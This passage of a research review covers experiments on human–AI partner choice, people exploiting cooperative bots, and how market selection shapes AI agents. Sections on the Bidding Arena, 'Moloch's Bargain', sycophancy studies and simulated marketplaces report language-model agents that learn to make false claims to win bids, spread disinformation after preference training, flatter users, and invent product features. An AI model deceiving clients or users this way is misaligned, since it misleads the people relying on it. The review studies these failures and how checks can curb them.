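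Collina and colleagues checked both conditions on the opinion surveys, this time with demographic groups as the users. Errors were 30 to 40 percent larger under the stricter condition. Some groups were consistently harder to match. Among ideological groups, the models matched very conservative Americans worst.

In this extension, as in the original model, a user's utility depends only on her own action and the state of the world. The theorems could therefore hold even in a market where every agent helps its user take advantage of strangers, which fits the prediction about third parties.

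Personalization may also undermine the competition that makes it useful. An agent gets to know its user over months of conversation, while a rival starts with nothing. *Memory Power Asymmetry in Human-AI Relationships* (2025) argues that these memories make leaving harder and help leading firms keep their users. The theorem compares the user's result with what a perfectly aligned provider could achieve using only information that the competing providers share. Its guarantee therefore doesn't cover what only one agent has learned about her, and that agent's provider may be able to use this knowledge for its own ends without losing her. If she could take her history to rival providers, they would have that information too, and the guarantee would cover it.

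## How people choose between human and AI partners

The market-alignment theorems assume that the user knows how every agent behaves, but real users have to find this out, and their alternative to an AI agent is often another person. In *Humans learn to prefer trustworthy AI over human partners*, Jiang, Brinkmann and colleagues (2025) built a small market in which people chose between human and AI partners.

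### A market with people and bots on offer

Each group had five selectors and ten candidates. In mixed groups, five of the candidates were bots running on GPT-4o, a language model OpenAI released in 2024. Every round, each selector received 10 points and met two candidates. The selector could keep the points or give them all to one candidate. If the selector gave them away, the experimenters tripled them to 30 and the candidate chose how many to return, so the selector gained only if the candidate returned more than 10.

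Selectors could first send both candidates a question, and each candidate wrote a reply. After the round, all three players saw what the others had decided, including what the rejected candidate would have returned. The same three never met again, and selectors could not look up how a particular candidate had behaved in earlier rounds, so they could learn only what candidates were like in general.

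Jiang and colleagues gave the bots the rules and an invented personality, but no strategy and no memory of earlier rounds. The bots were generous by default and did not adjust their offers to compete.

The three experiments had 975 participants in total. In the first, the researchers did not tell participants that some candidates might be bots. Bots returned 19.1 points on average and humans 11.4, so a selector who always chose bots would have nearly doubled her points. Yet selectors chose bots about as often as humans (41 percent of the time versus 45 percent).

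Selectors could have used the length of the replies as a clue. The bots' replies averaged 120 characters and the humans' 48, although the bots were told to write no more than one sentence. A selector who always picked the longer reply would have earned more than the real selectors did. Many people suspected that bots were present, but they were poor judges of it. In the mixed groups, 83 percent thought there were bots, and so did 55 percent in groups that had none.

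*Miscalibrated trust hinders effective partner choices in human-AI collectives*, a conference paper by the same researchers on the first two experiments, reports that selectors missed their best option 43 percent of the time in mixed groups, compared with 32 percent in all-human groups. They still earned more in the mixed groups, because even a careless choice often got them a generous bot.

### Credit for the wrong candidates

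Selectors also guessed how much each candidate would return. In all-human groups their guesses were about right. In mixed groups they expected 13.7 points from the candidates that were bots, over five fewer than the bots returned, and 12.8 from the humans, slightly more than the humans returned. Their guesses about humans got worse with experience, going from about one point too low in the first round to four points too high in the last.

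Jiang and colleagues explain this with a standard model of learning. Someone who expects a return of B and gets R changes the expectation to

B + α × (R − B),

where α, the learning rate, is a number between 0 and 1 that measures how strongly one surprise changes the expectation. The researchers added the possibility that a surprise from a bot also changes what the selector expects from humans, and the reverse, each with its own learning rate.

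Suppose a selector expects 12 points from every partner, human or bot. After each investment, she adjusts her expectation for that partner's kind by 0.3 of the difference between the actual and expected return, and her expectation for the other kind by 0.2 of it. She first invests in a bot that returns 19, which is 7 more than she expected, so she now expects 14.1 from bots and 13.4 from humans. She then invests in a human who returns 11, which is 2.4 less than she expected, and her expectations fall to 13.6 for bots and 12.7 for humans. She now expects similar returns from both, although the bot returned 8 points more than the human. If she had applied each difference only to the partner's own kind, she would expect 14.1 from bots and 11.7 from humans.

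When identities were hidden, a simpler model that assumed selectors learned about all candidates as one class predicted their guesses as well as the full model did. Because the bots were more generous than the humans, being judged as one class therefore helped the human candidates and hurt the bots. Unlike the good candidates in the hidden-quality example, the bots could not withdraw, so they kept raising the average.

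### What labels changed

In the second experiment, the researchers told everyone that some candidates could be bots, and in half the groups an icon showed which ones were. Selectors in those groups at first avoided bots, choosing them 36 percent of the time in the first two rounds and humans 53 percent. They did not expect bots to return less than humans, so they seem to have avoided bots for some reason other than the points.

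By the second half of the game, selectors chose bots 54 percent of the time and humans 39 percent. In the last round they expected 18.2 points from a bot and 13.4 from a human. Labels also reduced what selectors lost through bad choices, from 3.9 points a round to 2.7.

Promises explain part of the change. Both kinds of candidate often promised to return a certain number of points. The bots kept their promises, while the humans tended to return less than they had promised, especially in later rounds. Selectors gradually learned to discount human promises whether or not candidates were labelled. They learned to believe the bots only when candidates were labelled, because they could then tell which promises came from the kind of candidate that had kept them before.

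In the third experiment, groups played 18 rounds instead of 10. With labels, selectors again moved from humans to bots. Without labels, bots also led in the second half, 50 percent to 41, but this was because selectors invested in humans less often and kept their points instead. Selectors whose guesses were least accurate did this most often. Hiding who was a bot therefore reduced trade as well as misdirecting it.

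The "AI" label was so useful here because the bots were all generous and much alike. Jiang and colleagues gave the same task to several other language models, and all but one small model returned more than people did. But the researchers accept that companies may build agents for purposes other than being helpful. If some bots returned 19 points and others 3, selectors would need to know whose bot they were dealing with, which an "AI" label would not show.

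### Why the human candidates did not outbid the bots

The human candidates did not give more when they faced more generous rivals, contrary to the theory of competitive altruism. In the first experiment, they returned about as much in mixed groups as in all-human ones. In the second, they returned less than before once labels had led selectors to choose bots more often. They won fewer investments but kept more of each, so their earnings held steady. Over 18 rounds, keeping more of each investment no longer made up for winning fewer, and their earnings fell.

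Jiang and colleagues point out that candidates in their experiment could not build individual reputations. In Barclay and Willer's experiment, the onlooker saw each player's gift before choosing between them, but here each selector saw only a written reply and did not know what the candidate had returned before. A candidate who raised his return from 12 points to 19 lost 7 points and became no more likely to win the next investment than any other human.

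He did improve selectors' opinion of human candidates, but he shared that benefit with four others. Suppose that by giving up 7 points he raised the later earnings of each of the five humans by 2 points. Together they would gain 10 points, more than he gave up, but he would get back only 2. The human candidates therefore faced a social dilemma, in which each did better by letting the others improve humans' reputation. In the second experiment's labelled groups, selectors chose humans more often where humans returned more (a correlation of 0.62 across 15 groups), which is consistent with humans sharing a reputation. This evidence is only suggestive, because there were few groups and the experiment did not control how much humans returned.

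The researchers also suggest that the human candidates felt little pressure, because selectors initially favoured humans and continued to underestimate bots.

Either way, the result is weak evidence against competitive altruism, which requires that choosers can see who has been generous. It is better evidence of what happens when choosers can distinguish classes of candidates but not individual candidates. A translator with her own customer ratings has more reason to respond to competition from AI than these candidates had.

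### When only the label differs

In that market, the partners labelled human and those labelled AI behaved differently. Godazgar, Mutzner and Yasseri (2026) removed that difference in *The cost of being seen as AI in group bargaining*. Their 2,234 participants bargained in groups of three over how to divide 12 points, and any two players could make a deal without the third. Each player's screen labelled the opponents as human or AI, but all the players were people, and none knew how they were labelled on the others' screens.

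In groups with both labels, players labelled AI earned about 18 percent less per round than players labelled human. They were included in 83.5 percent of final deals, compared with 88.2 percent for those labelled human, but most of the earnings gap came from worse terms within the deals. Players labelled human who faced one opponent of each kind opened by offering an average of 3.3 points to the opponent labelled human and 2.4 to the one labelled AI.

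The gap showed no clear change over ten rounds, whereas Jiang's selectors overcame their initial preference for humans in about the same time. One likely reason is that Jiang's selectors could learn that bots paid better, since each bot returned seven or eight points more than a human. Bargainers who expected little from an "AI" met a player who behaved like any other person, so experience gave them no strong reason to treat that player better than the rest. The games also differ in other ways, so this comparison is only a rough guide.

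Godazgar and colleagues told some participants that the AI players were independent agents and others that they were acting for a person. The gap between human and AI players was about the same in both cases, at £0.160 a round for independent agents and £0.148 for those acting for a person. Someone who sends an AI agent to bargain may therefore get worse terms even if it bargains exactly as they would.

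That gives people a reason to hide their use of AI. Petrova (2026), in *Knowing an AI is involved ruins human trust in social games*, reports on experiments in which people became less trusting, fair and cooperative when they knew that a program was making their partner's decisions. When they were unsure, they behaved normally, and they often secretly handed their own decisions to the program. Disclosure helped Jiang's selectors, but the penalty falls first on the agent and whoever it represents, so candidates are unlikely to volunteer it, although the European Union's AI Act requires disclosure in some circumstances.

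### People stay with agents that seem warm

Jiang's selectors were slow to choose bots even though they expected at least as much from them as from humans, so they must have cared about something besides points. The earlier *Warmth and Competence in Human-Agent Cooperation* (McKee, Bai and Fiske, 2022) measured what else people might care about in a partner.

Participants played a video game called Coins. Two players, each with their own colour, move around a room collecting coins of either colour. In the original version, a player earns 1 point for any coin, but taking a coin of the other player's colour also costs that other player 2 points. Each player gains by taking every coin in reach, yet both do better if each takes only coins of their own colour. For this experiment, the researchers added 2 points to every payoff so that nobody could lose points.

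McKee and colleagues trained two kinds of agent by trial and error. Selfish agents learned to take every coin. Prosocial agents, which the researchers had set up to value the other player's score too, learned to leave that player's coins alone. The researchers also made a clumsy version of each kind by replacing about half its moves with random ones.

In the third study, 301 people each played for a minute with one of the four agents and rated how warm, well-intentioned, competent and intelligent it seemed. They then learned there would be another round, which they could play with the same agent or alone.

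The warmer an agent seemed, the more likely people were to keep it. The odds ratio was 2.10 per unit of rated warmth, so a rating one unit higher corresponds to a rise from a 50 percent chance of keeping the agent to about 68 percent. How competent the agent seemed made no detectable difference. People's impressions also predicted their choice better than their own score did (0.24 versus 0.10 on a scale of fit from 0 to 1).

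People still rated prosocial agents much warmer than selfish ones, so their impressions of warmth partly reflected how the agents had treated them. The agents in Coins could not talk, but an agent that can may also seem warm because it flatters people, as sycophantic chatbots do, and its warmth is then a poorer guide to how it treats them.

More surprisingly, competence had no effect. In the first two studies, where about 200 people compared pairs of agents, participants even leaned towards the less competent of two equally warm ones. The Coins game may encourage this, because a skilful opponent gets to the coins first. But *Human–AI collaboration* describes a similar pattern when people worked alongside an AI on a shared task. An agent's productivity only weakly predicted whether people liked working with it, and they particularly disliked falling behind it. *Low perceived warmth of AI agents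 reduces trust towards them* reports that trust in human partners also seems to depend more on warmth than on competence.

McKee and colleagues offered no other agents in the third study, so participants who left an agent played alone. Their choices show when people prefer an agent to no partner, but people who keep a cold, capable agent only because the alternative is playing alone might all leave it if a warmer one became available.

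### Do people exploit machines that cooperate?

Either the person or the AI agent can defect, and several experiments suggest that people defect more readily against machines than against other people.

*Algorithm exploitation* (2021) reports nine experiments in which people played simple games with either a person or an AI agent. Participants expected the AI to cooperate about as much as a person would, but cooperated less with it than with a person, so distrust cannot explain their behaviour. For *Human cooperation with artificial agents varies across countries* (2025), Karpus, Shirai and colleagues repeated two of the games in Japan and compared the results with the earlier American ones.

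One was a trust game with two moves. The first player could end the game, leaving both with 30 points, or trust the second player, who then chose either to give both players 70 points or to take 100 and leave the first player with nothing. The other was a Prisoner's Dilemma played once. The table gives the percentage of people who cooperated.

| | US, with a human | US, with an AI | Japan, with a human | Japan, with an AI |
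|---|---|---|---|---|
| First player trusts | 74 | 78 | 68 | 79 |
| Second player repays trust | 75 | 34 | 66 | 56 |
| Prisoner's Dilemma | 49 | 36 | 41 | 42 |

The second row is the most informative, because the second player already knew that the first had cooperated and so did not risk being exploited. Americans repaid an AI less than half as often as they repaid a person. In Japan the difference was small enough to be due to chance. First players in both countries trusted an AI at least as readily as they trusted a person.

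Participants also rated their feelings from 0 to 6. Those who had exploited an AI reported an average guilt of 2.5 in Japan and 0.7 in the United States. Guilt could explain the difference in behaviour, but participants rated it only after the game, and those who would have felt guiltiest about exploiting an AI presumably didn't do so, which would leave them out of these averages.

Karpus and colleagues collected the Japanese data in 2021, before most people had talked to a chatbot, and participants could not converse with the AI players in these games. Conversation may help people cooperate with AI. In *Playing Against the Machine*, Anwar and Georgalos (2026) had 126 people play repeated Prisoner's Dilemmas with GPT-5.2, an OpenAI model, and chat with it. Cooperation was high and at first comparable to cooperation between people.

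People's willingness to cooperate with an AI agent also depends on how the agent behaves. In an experiment with 1,152 people, first described in *Overcoming the Machine Penalty with Imperfectly Fair AI Agents* (2024), Wang and colleagues gave language-model agents selfish, cooperative or fair personas. In the published version, *LLM agents overcome the machine penalty when acting fairly* (2026), people cooperated with fair agents as much as with other people, but cooperated less with selfish or altruistic agents. The main results were the same when the researchers didn't reveal that the agents were machines, so people were not just reacting to being told what their partner was.

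### Why an agent that is easy to exploit may be popular

A tendency to exploit machines can affect which partner people choose, as well as how they treat an AI partner, because someone who means to exploit a partner will look for one that allows it.

A partner who always cooperates is at least as good for everyone as one who plays tit-for-tat, and much better for anyone willing to defect. With the Prisoner's Dilemma payoffs used earlier, someone who always cooperates gets 3 a round from either partner. Someone who always defects gets 4 every round from the unconditional cooperator, but only once from the tit-for-tat player.

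With a human partner, guilt can cancel this advantage. Suppose exploiting a generous partner feels as bad as losing g points. The partner is worth 3 or 4 − g to the chooser, whichever is larger. If g is 2 for a human partner, the chooser will cooperate, and an unconditional giver is worth no more to her than a fair partner. If g is close to zero for an AI, she will defect, and the AI is worth almost 4. An AI can be more attractive than an equally generous person because people feel less guilty about exploiting it. If guilt is what restrains people, this extra attraction should be weaker in Japan than in the United States.

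The experiments above don't test this directly. Jiang's selectors chose bots for what the bots gave back, and they couldn't exploit a bot because they could only hand over points or keep them.

Some players of Coins noticed that they could exploit their partners. One wrote that an agent's caution "made them seem easy to pick on", though the player denied wanting to. Others felt guilty about having taken a prosocial agent's coins, which fits poorly with the idea that people feel no guilt about exploiting machines. Prosocial agents were both pleasant and easy to exploit, so either quality could explain their popularity. A preference for less competent agents could equally reflect a wish to exploit them or a dislike of being outplayed.

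The bargaining experiment seems to point the other way. Players labelled human offered less to an "AI", but when both kinds of opponent were available, 63 percent of their two-player deals were with the "human". If they had been looking for someone to exploit, they should have preferred the "AI". However, the players labelled AI were people who didn't know about the label and had no reason to accept a poor deal. Their partners kept 5.4 of the 12 points, compared with 5.3 in deals with a "human", a difference that could be chance. A fairer test would let people choose between agents that differ only in whether they retaliate.

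Natural selection removes animals that let their partners exploit them, but a provider that earns money whenever people use its agent may profit from one that tolerates any treatment. This changes when the agent deals with others on its user's behalf, for example by negotiating a purchase. The seller would prefer an agent that concedes easily, but the user pays for every concession and so has good reason to choose a tougher one.

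### What people do to the next human partner

Dealing with a machine can also affect people who had no part in the choice. Harrell and Traeger (2025), in *Evidence of spillovers from (non)cooperative human-bot to human-human interactions*, ran two experiments with 4,171 Americans. Each participant played ten rounds of the Prisoner's Dilemma with a partner described as either a bot or a person. The partner was always a program, and it behaved the same way under either description. It followed one of four strategies: always cooperate, always defect, choose at random or play tit-for-tat. Participants then played ten more rounds with a real person.

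Participants cooperated less with a supposed bot than with a supposed person, and they were especially likely to take advantage of a bot that always cooperated. They also cooperated less with a real person afterwards if their earlier partner had been a supposed bot. The odds of cooperating were 0.48 times as high in the first experiment and 0.74 times as high in the second. For someone who would otherwise cooperate 60 percent of the time, that means a drop to about 42 percent in the first and 53 percent in the second.

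In the first experiment, people who had played with a "bot" were also more likely to suspect that their next partner was not real, and this suspicion might explain the drop in cooperation. When Harrell and Traeger changed how they matched players in the second experiment, the difference in suspicion disappeared but a smaller drop in cooperation remained, so the second estimate is more reliable.

The second experiment also measured empathy before play began. People felt less empathy towards a partner they believed was a bot, and this difference statistically accounted for part of the later drop. The researchers did not manipulate empathy, so its role is less certain than the drop itself.

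The earlier partner's behaviour also mattered, about equally for "bots" and "people". Participants whose earlier partner had played tit-for-tat or always cooperated were more cooperative with the next person than those whose partner had chosen at random, although in the second experiment this benefit faded within about five rounds. Those whose partner had always defected became less cooperative as the rounds went on. A cooperative bot can therefore offset some of the harm that comes from its being a bot.

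Tit-for-tat had a larger estimated benefit than unconditional cooperation in both experiments, though the difference could be due to chance. If the difference is real, people who choose the agent that never retaliates may be choosing the one that does less to make them good partners for others. Harrell and Traeger assigned partners at random, which makes their comparison fair but doesn't show whether bots have the same effect on people who would choose one for themselves.

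## What competition for selection does to AI agents

When people pick some AI agents over others, they affect which agents will be available later. A provider can drop agents that lose money and copy those that succeed. An agent that loses a customer can rewrite its instructions before it tries again. A provider can also train a model on the answers people preferred, which changes the model itself, not just what it says to one customer. In each case, agents shift towards whatever gets them chosen, which may not be what users need.

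### Copying the agents that survive

Copying is the closest of the three to natural selection. In *LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market*, Pilgrim, Krupenye and colleagues (2026) simulated markets in which 20 agents did arithmetic for pay. All the agents ran on Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 and differed only in their prompts. Each started with 1,000 units of currency. In each of 25 rounds, they all got the same problem, which involved two multiplications of five-digit numbers and a subtraction. Each agent earned 100 units for submitting an answer, right or wrong.

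An agent whose balance fell below zero left the market. To replace it, the program picked one of the five most profitable agents at random and had the model rewrite that agent's prompt with some variation, like a mutation in inherited genes. The agents had no memory, and nobody told them how payment worked or whether their answers were right, so they could not adjust their behaviour to earn more.

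In some markets, agents paid a fine of 500 units for each wrong answer, so they had to be right 80 percent of the time to break even. In others, agents paid nothing for errors but 1 unit for every token (a word or part of a word) they wrote, so they had to use 100 tokens or fewer to break even.

| Market | Accuracy in round 1 | Accuracy in round 25 | Tokens in round 1 | Tokens in round 25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
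| Fines for errors | 37% | 94% | 312 | 443 |
| Charges for tokens | 37% | 10% | 309 | 160 |
| Neutral | 38% | 67% | 310 | 383 |

The neutral populations had no payments. Each round, the program removed two agents at random and copied others at random, so any change had to come from chance or from the rewriting itself. Accuracy still rose from 38 to 67 percent, perhaps because the model tends to make prompts more elaborate when it rewrites them. With only ten populations, that rise could be chance, but it means selection may not have caused all of the improvement in the markets with fines. Compared with the neutral populations, fines raised accuracy by 27 percentage points, while token charges lowered it by 57.

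Accuracy fell in the token market, even though no rule rewarded wrong answers, because agents that write out their working use more tokens and make fewer mistakes. Biologists call two traits correlated when they share a cause, so that selection on one also changes the other. Across all 1,751 agents, the correlation between accuracy and token use was 0.82. It was nearly as strong in the neutral populations, so it comes from the model and not from the market. Surviving prompts included "Double-check your calculations" in the markets with fines and "You are a silent calculator" in the token markets.

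These agents neglected the unrewarded part of the job without knowing there was anything to gain, unlike Holmström and Milgrom's worker, who wanted a bonus. A provider that keeps copying the agents that are cheapest to run could therefore end up with careless ones without anyone intending it.

Copying also made the agents more alike. By the last round, descendants of a single founding prompt made up an average of 93 percent of the population in the token markets, compared with 32 percent in the neutral ones. In eight of the ten token markets, all 20 agents had the same founder. A customer who wanted accurate sums would have had few better agents to switch to.

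However, a payment rule stood in for customers in these markets. A customer who needed the sums would soon notice that nine in ten were wrong and stop paying. A collapse on this scale is more likely where customers cannot or do not check the work.

### Rewriting the pitch after losing

An agent that can reflect on a failure can adapt without waiting for its provider to replace it. In *Evolving Deception*, Ying, Dai and colleagues (2026) tested what agents learn from losing in a simulation called the Bidding Arena. In each of 50 scenarios, two agents competed for a client's job. Each agent had a private profile with its true skills, prices and timelines.

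In one scenario, a client wants an online shop built within 14 days for at most $5,000. One bidder charges at least $3,500 but needs 21 days, and the other needs 10 days but charges at least $6,500. Neither can meet both requirements, so an honest bidder has to admit that it will miss the deadline or exceed the budget. GPT-4o played the client and chose a winner from the bidders' statements alone. It also played an auditor, which could see the bidders' profiles and counted false claims but had no influence on the result.

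After a session, one of the bidders learned whether it had won, analysed why, and rewrote its strategy. The table gives results, in percentages, before and after one revision for six models whose instructions neither allowed nor forbade deception.

| Model | Bids won | Sessions with a false claim | Turns with a false claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-Max | 8 → 44 | 88 → 94 | 52 → 68 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 4 → 20 | 84 → 92 | 40 → 60 |
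| Kimi-K2 | 2 → 32 | 88 → 92 | 44 → 56 |
| GPT-5 | 6 → 48 | 94 → 98 | 64 → 78 |
| Grok-4 | 10 → 40 | 86 → 90 | 36 → 48 |
| Gemini-2.5-Pro | 4 → 36 | 90 → 96 | 54 → 70 |

The agents were already deceptive before their first loss, but after revising they spread false claims over more of the conversation. These claims do not seem to have been simple mistakes. When Ying and colleagues asked agents that had revised without guidance to assess their own statements, the agents acknowledged every deception the auditor had found.

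The increase in wins is harder to interpret. The client had to name one of the two bidders, so their win rates should add up to 100 percent. But in the single-round contests used as the baseline, neither bidder won more than 10 percent of the time, and the paper does not explain why. Some of the gain may come from whatever kept the baseline so low.

Ying and colleagues also argue that deception works in more situations than honesty does. They advised some agents to deceive and others to be honest, let them develop a strategy in one scenario, and tested it in nine new ones. Gemini and Qwen won every new contest after being advised to deceive, while Qwen won only 67 percent after being advised to be honest. Agents that had not revised their strategy won between 11 and 22 percent.

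But the agents given honest advice still made false claims. In a related test, Gemini and Kimi made more than five per session after that advice, compared with fewer than four after revising without guidance, though the claims made after the advice came in fewer turns. The experiment therefore compares two kinds of advice and does not show how a truthful bidder would have done.

The paper calls deception an evolutionarily stable strategy, but the experiment cannot establish this, because one bidder revised only once, against a rival that never revised. Nobody tested whether an honest bidder could do well among deceivers, for instance after clients had learned to discount bidders' promises.

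The client could not learn that, because it never saw the work delivered. Human experts were about as easily persuaded, and when they read 50 of the sessions, they picked the same winner as GPT-4o 96 percent of the time. In the employment example, slacking was worthwhile if the relationship was sure to end anyway, and in the Bidding Arena every relationship ends once the client has chosen.

### Training on what an audience likes

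El and Zou (2025), in *Moloch's Bargain*, changed the models themselves. They had two small open models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, write sales pitches for real products, campaign statements for real candidates and social media posts about real news, and instructed them to stay faithful to the source material. A simulated audience of 20 characters, played by GPT-4o-mini, read two versions of each text and chose one.

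El and Zou then trained each model on the texts that most of the audience had preferred. In a variation, they also trained it to predict what audience members had thought of both texts. Afterwards GPT-4o checked new texts for several kinds of harmful content, and the table shows the percentage of texts in which it found each kind.

| Content | Model | Before training | Trained on choices | Trained on choices and comments |
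|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misrepresentation in sales pitches | Qwen | 0.91 | 1.43 | 1.27 |
| | Llama | 2.28 | 2.41 | 2.60 |
| Populist language in campaign statements | Qwen | 26.69 | 30.01 | 29.87 |
| | Llama | 23.02 | 24.45 | 24.97 |
| Disinformation in campaign statements | Qwen | 5.70 | 6.97 | 7.23 |
| | Llama | 5.08 | 6.41 | 6.41 |
| Disinformation in social media posts | Qwen | 1.66 | 3.97 | 4.79 |
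| | Llama | 7.78 | 6.64 | 5.53 |
| Encouragement of unsafe acts in posts | Qwen | 1.60 | 1.69 | 1.86 |
| | Llama | 0.98 | 1.24 | 1.37 |

Most of the rates rose, but from a low level. The paper's summary reports 188.6 percent more disinformation on social media, which is Qwen's increase from 1.66 to 4.79 percent of posts. "Disinformation" here means any number that is missing from the source, such as 80 deaths in a post when the article gives at least 78. Llama's disinformation fell by up to 29 percent. Qwen's misrepresentation in sales rose by 57 or 40 percent, depending on the training method, from about 9 misleading pitches for 1,024 products to about 15 or 13.

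The results also depended on the audience. El and Zou repeated the experiment with characters described only by age, sex, education, income and whether they lived in a city. On average, misrepresentation and populist language rose again, disinformation in campaign statements did not change, and encouragement of unsafe acts fell slightly.

The researchers also tested whether real people shared the simulated audience's taste. They showed participants pairs of product descriptions, one written by Llama before training and the other after training on choices and comments. People preferred the trained model's text in 520 of 925 comparisons, or 56 percent. Each person judged up to 25 pairs, so the evidence is somewhat weaker than 925 independent answers would be. The test also covered only one model and only sales.

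Misleading claims cannot explain much of that preference. About 3 more of Llama's pitches in every 1,000 contained misrepresentations, far too few to win an extra 6 comparisons in every 100. Qwen's pitches became more misleading but won at most about 50.5 percent of contests against the untrained model's. Buyers were probably responding mostly to something else, such as livelier wording, and the false claims came with it, much as errors came with short answers in the token markets. If so, a provider could remove false texts from the training data without losing many sales.

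### Do users select for flattery?

Users might select directly for sycophancy, since the person choosing the agent is also the one it flatters. The best evidence that the market limits sycophancy comes from *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (Conlon and Schwardmann, 2026). In the study, 1,510 Americans each made ten decisions from a set of 30, such as how much of $3 to give to a stranger or how to invest some money. Participants first indicated which way they were leaning. They then decided either without help, after a short conversation with an ordinary chatbot, or after one with a chatbot instructed to make them feel confident about their leaning.

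Even the ordinary chatbot was sycophantic. On average, 62 percent of the considerations it raised supported the participant's leaning, compared with 77 percent for the more sycophantic version. Of 249 researchers surveyed, 82 percent predicted that such conversations would push people further apart.

The ordinary chatbot instead narrowed the gap between people who leaned in opposite directions. Without a conversation, the two groups' average choices differed by 1.03 standard deviations, a measure of how widely choices vary. The ordinary chatbot reduced this difference by 0.22, about a fifth. The more sycophantic version left it roughly unchanged, so the extra flattery cancelled the moderating effect.

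A likely reason is that even an agreeable chatbot mentions points people have overlooked. The ordinary chatbot also made people more accurate on tasks with a correct answer. But the tasks were mostly about money and involved little personal pride. Conlon and Schwardmann accept that flattery could do more damage when someone asks about politics or a quarrel.

To see what companies supply, the researchers then sent the experiment's 60 standard opening messages to 54 other models from eight companies. Every model raised more points for the user's leaning than against it. About two thirds were less sycophantic than the ordinary chatbot in the experiment, and all were less sycophantic than the exaggerated version. If companies were winning users by flattering them more and more, sycophancy might have risen over time, but it had shown no clear upward trend since 2024.

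Participants did not want more sycophancy either. After each conversation they said whether they would like the same chatbot again, and the researchers acted on some of these answers. The more sycophantic version scored slightly lower for usefulness and enjoyment. Overall, about 65 percent wanted the same chatbot again. The share was 1.5 points lower for the more sycophantic version, which could be chance. Using a newer model instead of an older one raised the share by more than 5 points.

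This seems to conflict with *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, in which most people chose the sycophantic AI. But the participants were discussing personal problems, and their other options were an AI that avoided taking sides and one that challenged them. Those who chose the sycophantic AI tended to say it understood them best and was the easiest to talk to, while those who chose the challenging one tended to say it gave the most objective advice.

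In two studies reported in *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (Naveed and Fain, 2026), about 400 people either discussed policy with an AI model or got its feedback on emails they had written. Each person used one of four versions of the same model: an ordinary one, one told to prioritize accuracy over agreement, and two told to be mildly or strongly sycophantic. People found the version told to prioritize accuracy less respectful and less satisfying than the other three. They did not rate the sycophantic versions higher than the ordinary one, but with about 50 people per version in each study, the studies could have missed small differences.

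These results suggest that an agent loses approval if it is less agreeable than people are used to, but gains little by being more agreeable. Biologists call selection against both extremes stabilising selection. Here there is good evidence of selection against agents that are not agreeable enough, but only weak evidence of selection against those that are too agreeable.

A level of sycophancy can be stable without being good. On a test of factual knowledge in which a simulated user kept disputing the answers, the ordinary version was right 60 percent of the time, the version told to be accurate 82 percent, and the strongly sycophantic version 9 percent. A provider could improve its ordinary assistant by making it harder to talk out of a correct answer, but might get lower ratings as a result.

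Ratings also do not measure whether users leave an assistant. *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI* (2026), an analysis of users' discussions of ChatGPT, found that about 1.3 percent of the discussions mentioned losing trust because of sycophancy. Other users valued the validation, and some felt it had helped their mental health. The 1.3 percent figure does not show how many people switched to another assistant.

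Longer use does not seem to put people off sycophantic AI. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* also reports a three-week study of 1,364 people, in which those who talked to a sycophantic AI felt more and more understood by it. By the end, they were nearly as inclined to ask it for personal advice as to ask friends and family. They were also slightly less satisfied with their interactions with other people than those who used a neutral AI (5.51 versus 5.70 on a seven-point scale). Users may not connect that with the AI, and so would have no reason to leave it.

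### What changes when someone checks

Only one of these markets fined agents for wrong answers, and its agents became more accurate. Pilgrim and colleagues did not run a market that both fined errors and charged for tokens, but their results suggest how much checking such a market would need.

By the last round, agents in the markets with fines wrote 283 more tokens per problem than those in the token markets, and were right 84 percentage points more often. If the market checked every answer, the careful agents would avoid 420 units in fines per round, more than the 283 they would spend on extra tokens. If it checked only some answers, the fines avoided would fall in proportion, so careful agents would save more than they spent only if it checked more than about two thirds. Tripling the fine would lower that threshold to between a fifth and a quarter, so rare checks can be enough, but only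 if the penalties are heavy.

Online marketplaces often can't check sellers' claims, because only the seller knows whether a jacket is really waterproof. In *Paying for Honesty Without Knowing the Truth*, Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested whether customer complaints can replace such checks. Language models played merchants that wrote their own product listings. Although they were instructed to be honest, competing merchants invented features in 63 to 80 percent of listings, depending on the model.

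The marketplace in this simulation saw only the rate of complaints, D, some of which came from satisfied buyers by mistake. It gave each merchant a reputation r between 0 and 1, which buyers saw as a star rating, and after each round reduced it by

c × (1 + λr) × max(0, D − τ).

The constant c sets the overall severity. The threshold τ, which Yang and colleagues set at about 7.5 percent, protects honest merchants, who lose nothing while complaints stay below it. The factor 1 + λr makes the penalty heavier for merchants with good reputations, because buyers examine a trusted seller's claims less closely and so complain less often about the same lie. With λ at about 3.6, a merchant with a perfect reputation loses about 4.6 times as much as one with no reputation left for the same excess of complaints.

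A merchant with a lower reputation made fewer sales, which protected buyers even if the merchant kept lying. To get merchants to change, Yang and colleagues also added a short note whenever a merchant's score fell, reminding it to watch its reputation and sales and to reconsider what might have hurt them. Merchants then invented far fewer features, except for those whose reputation stayed high regardless of what they did.

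The researchers also checked that the timing of an extra note alone did not explain the change. Describing the reputation rule in the prompt was not enough to make merchants correct themselves in the same way. Agents may therefore need help connecting a lost sale with the false claim that caused it, but a merchant's owner has good reason to provide that help once lying starts to lose customers.

Ratings can fail to deter cheating when they arrive too late. Lei, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Strategic Exploitation in LLM Agent Markets*, simulated a market in which GPT-4o played both buyers and sellers. Sellers could make a cheap product and advertise it as a good one, and buyers learned its quality only after paying. Ratings were delayed, and sellers used this to cheat for several rounds before the ratings showed it. People do something similar when they no longer need a good reputation.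 Lei and colleagues cite a finding that negative feedback about eBay sellers rises by 44 percent before they leave the site.

In another version of the market, sellers could back a claim with a deposit. A buyer who suspected a lie could challenge the claim by paying a small fee to have the product checked, and received the deposit if the claim was false. Suppose a seller deposits 10 and saves 4 by delivering the cheap product. Cheating then loses money on average if buyers challenge it more than 40 percent of the time. Buyers have a reason to challenge if they expect to recover more than the fee.

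Deposits reduced deception, and the market still worked better with them when the researchers put sellers under financial pressure. Deposits also reduced cheating in an earlier experiment with AI sellers and human buyers. A seller can decline to make a deposit, but buyers can take that as a warning, since a deposit is less risky for an honest seller.

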